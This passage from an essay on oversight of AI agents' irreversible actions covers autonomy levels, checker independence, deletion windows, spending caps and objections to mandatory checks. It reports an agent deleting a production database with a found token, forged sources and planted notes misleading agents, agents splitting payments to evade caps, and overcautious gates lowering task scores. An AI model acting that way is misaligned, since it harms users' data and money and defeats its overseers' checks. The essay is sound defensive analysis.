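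The level then depends mostly on verifiability. If the settings file is the only evidence, the deletion belongs at L1, so the agent may recommend it but an engineer must decide and run the command. If the deletion tool looks up the latest order itself, the deletion can move to L2, where the agent may delete orders_2 once an engineer approves, but the engineer should form a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. If the shop also adds a delay and a tested way to restore the data, only the possible consequence rules out L4, which points to L3.

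However, the conditions overlap. A serious action with time for review always meets the conditions for L2, so the L1 and L3 versions of this deletion qualify for L2 as well. Ghanem doesn't say which level takes priority, although one of his examples raises the isolation of a production server from L2 to L3 once tested automatic restoration is in place. He also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "high" or "low". Two organisations could therefore follow the framework and treat the same deletion differently, so a regulator would have to settle both points.

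### Which sources are independent, and how can anyone tell?

A learned checker improves verifiability only if it doesn't share the agent's weaknesses. Ghanem lists six things that two systems can have in common, which the shop could use as a checklist:

| What they share | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Training data | The agent and checker learned from much of the same public code |
| Model lineage | Both descend from the same base model |
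| Training methods and vendor | One company trained both to judge actions in similar ways |
| Tools and context | Both read the same settings file |
| Method of checking | Both are language models, when a fixed program could look up the latest order |
| Standard of judgement | Both ask whether orders_2 is labelled "test", not whether the shop still needs it |

Buying the checker from another vendor addresses the third item and part of the second. For orders_2, the shared file probably matters more than the vendor, because in the payment experiment a forged source could fool models from every company whose models read it.

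Ghanem wants organisations to plant errors and use them to calculate the coincident-failure ratio between the agent and its checker, separately for each type of error. They would repeat the test whenever either system's model, vendor or fine-tuning changes. They would also keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, because an attacker who learned them could prepare for them.

This test is slow when the agent is reliable, because errors take a long time to accumulate. Suppose the checker misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of the agent's last 20 wrong deletions. That is three times the rate, but with only 20 errors the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 5.4. An agent that is right 99% of the time has to propose about 2,000 deletions to make 20 errors, and the count would restart with a new model. The shop could collect errors faster by giving the agent deliberately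 confusing cases, though these errors might not resemble its everyday mistakes. Excluding sources known to be shared, as Detroit does, is less precise but possible from the first day.

### When sources disagree or time runs out

When sources disagree, the software should stop and ask a person about the conflict, even if most of the sources favor the action. For example, if two checkers approve the deletion but orders_2 received an order this morning, someone should have to explain that order first. The agent should also have to report every query it ran, so that it can't leave out one whose result counts against the deletion.

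The rule needs a default for each kind of action in case nobody answers a request for corroboration. For example, the default might be to keep a database but to erase a stolen laptop. Claude Code's auto mode returns decisions to the user after repeatedly blocking actions, which helps only if the user is there.

British payment rules show how detailed a time limit has to be. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, explains when a bank may hold an outgoing payment. The bank needs reasonable grounds, based on facts, to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer, and an unusual payment isn't enough. It can hold the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or others, such as the police, up to a maximum of four business days.

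Firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious after four days but had found no more evidence. The FCA replied that a delay doesn't change the terms on which a bank can refuse a payment. The hold gives the bank time to collect evidence.

### Who answers for the result?

The rule should also specify who pays when a check goes wrong. A British bank must cover interest and charges that a hold directly causes, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not losses from a missed investment. No comparable rule exists for agents. The overview of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification for purchases by agents, raises the question of whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer or someone else should answer for a wrong payment. The protocol's signed records can show who agreed to what, but they don't determine who should bear the loss.

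The PocketOS deletion shows how several parties can share responsibility. The agent guessed, and PocketOS had left a powerful access token where the agent could find it. But in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

Ghanem proposes separating three jobs. An operator approves individual actions, a supervisor sets the agent's limits and can stop it, and a named owner answers for the outcome even when the agent acts alone. The owner should be independent of the team that runs the models. That may be impossible in a company with three engineers, but the company can still name the owner before the agent starts work.

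### Making the action reversible instead

The main alternative to better evidence is to make mistakes easier to undo. Before the PocketOS accident, customers who deleted a storage volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for volume deletions through the interface. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups.

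Suppose a window like this lets the shop undo 99 out of 100 mistaken deletions, with each interruption causing a loss of 50 units. The average loss from a mistake falls from 10,000 units to about 150, so the agent needs odds of about 150 to 1. It has only 99 to 1, but one approval from the ordinary checker in the earlier example would raise that to about 940 to 1. The delay and the check are enough together, but neither is enough alone. If one mistake in ten went unnoticed until the window closed, the agent would need about 1,050 to 1, slightly more than the 940 to 1 it would have with the approval.

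The window therefore has to be longer than it takes someone to notice the loss. Customers would report a missing order database within hours, but people might not open an archive of tax records until next year. A delay can also be unwelcome when the purpose is to remove something, such as leaked customer data.

The delay also has to cover every route to deletion. In June 2026, a Railway customer cleaning up empty duplicate projects deleted a live one by mistake. A reply in the support thread, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026), said that deletions through the command line or API were immediate and permanent. The thread alone doesn't show whether that was accurate, or whether the new window covered volumes but not whole projects. Another customer destroyed data with a command inside the database and asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received.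 The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called the two cases "very different scenarios".

Snapshots have similar gaps. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent treat an action as restorable only after the system confirms that it saved the earlier state. Otherwise, the action returns to its original class. Their tests also show why someone has to try the recovery in the real setting. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved plain-text draft in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor.

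Restoring a snapshot can also erase work done since it was taken, but Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a restore that creates a separate copy and leaves the current database unchanged. The shop could then compare the two.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It notes that ways to undo effects outside the system, such as payments, are even rarer.

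A spending cap can limit the loss from a payment that nobody can reverse, so the agent needs less certainty before paying. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* combines such caps with advance permission. The user signs a set of limits on a screen that no language model controls, and the agent can then buy anything that fits them. The merchant and the payment provider check each purchase against the limits with fixed code, and the permission should expire as soon as the task allows. These checks can stop an overpriced purchase, but not a useless one that fits the limits.

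### Objections to making it compulsory

Delay can do more harm than the error it prevents, as with the server leaking customer records. Ghanem accepts this and proposes that an accountable person agree in advance on reversible actions the agent may take at once, such as blocking a suspicious source for a limited time. The agent could disconnect the leaking server immediately and wait for evidence before deleting anything, much as the Soviet preliminary command separated preparation from launch. This approach fails when no reversible step would help, as with the stolen laptop. A mandate would have to list those cases and let the agent act on weaker evidence in them.

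Wrongly blocking actions also pushes people to switch checks off. Some Claude Code users bypass permission checks. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules letting shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command. Blocking can make agents less useful too. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that refused any change without a good enough way to undo it. Average task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and customer-service domain. One small model improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks, but a stronger one fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. These scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

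The best approach is to require checks on only a few irreversible actions and make those checks hard to remove. Anthropic already does some of this. Its auto mode sets aside users' broadest permission rules and is designed never to approve sending secrets outside. Nobody has shown that users would tolerate a compulsory check on every irreversible action.

An agent can avoid a limit by splitting one large action into small ones, for example by making twenty payments of $500 instead of one of $10,000. A limit on the total helps, especially if it applies to the whole account, so that several agents can't each use the full amount. AP2 forbids an agent to submit a second purchase under the same signed limits unless the merchant or payment provider rejected the first. Since that rule is addressed to the agent, the payment provider should also keep count of purchases.

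Some evidence suggests that tracking a whole session needn't add many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that applies once an agent has read data. From then on, any action that could send data outside counts as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule flagged all 29 identifiable attack actions, compared with 18 for a rule that looked at each action separately, and added only nine pauses across the 1,209 ordinary runs. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web visits as a way data could leak. The test used old records, so no agent could adapt to the rule.

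Hospitals provide the best evidence that compulsory double-checking can create false confidence. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them, but only 36 of these checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse had shared information that might sway the other. The required checks took 6.4 minutes each on average and did not significantly reduce errors. When nurses chose to double-check doses that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, perhaps because they were more attentive when they thought the check mattered.

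The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well independence works, but it does show that requiring a double-check mostly failed to produce an independent one. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* helps explain why. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, so they adopted a shared check that satisfied the paperwork but was "performative at best". However, *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study with a lower error rate under double-checking (2.12 per 1,000 doses) than under single-checking (2.98), as well as a concern that a second check spreads responsibility.

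The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Extra guards can share a weakness, leave the work to each other, or encourage managers to take more risks. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Sagan's argument is a warning about how to add checks, and it doesn't show that extra checks are useless. Software can also keep the two judgments separate in a way that staff on a busy hospital ward can't, by hiding the agent's recommendation until the engineer has answered. A named owner would still be responsible for the action, however many people approved it.

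An attacker could use the check to stall an agent, for instance by planting doubts in an invoice so that the agent never pays the supplier. Planted notes blocked correct payments in the payment experiment, and adding an ordinary program solved the problem. A time limit also keeps a dispute from lasting forever, but the agent can't always go ahead when time runs out, or an attacker could get a fraudulent payment through by causing enough delay. Anything still disputed at the deadline should go to a person through a route the attacker can't flood, although nobody seems to have tested how well this would work.

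Small firms may be unable to pay several vendors or find a second engineer. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of hospital practice, lists the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers. But a shop can look up the latest order without a second vendor, and a hosting company can set a deletion window for all its customers. Measuring independence is harder for a small shop to afford, because it will rarely see enough errors. Vendors could test independence for everyone, preferably with test cases that someone else wrote and kept secret.
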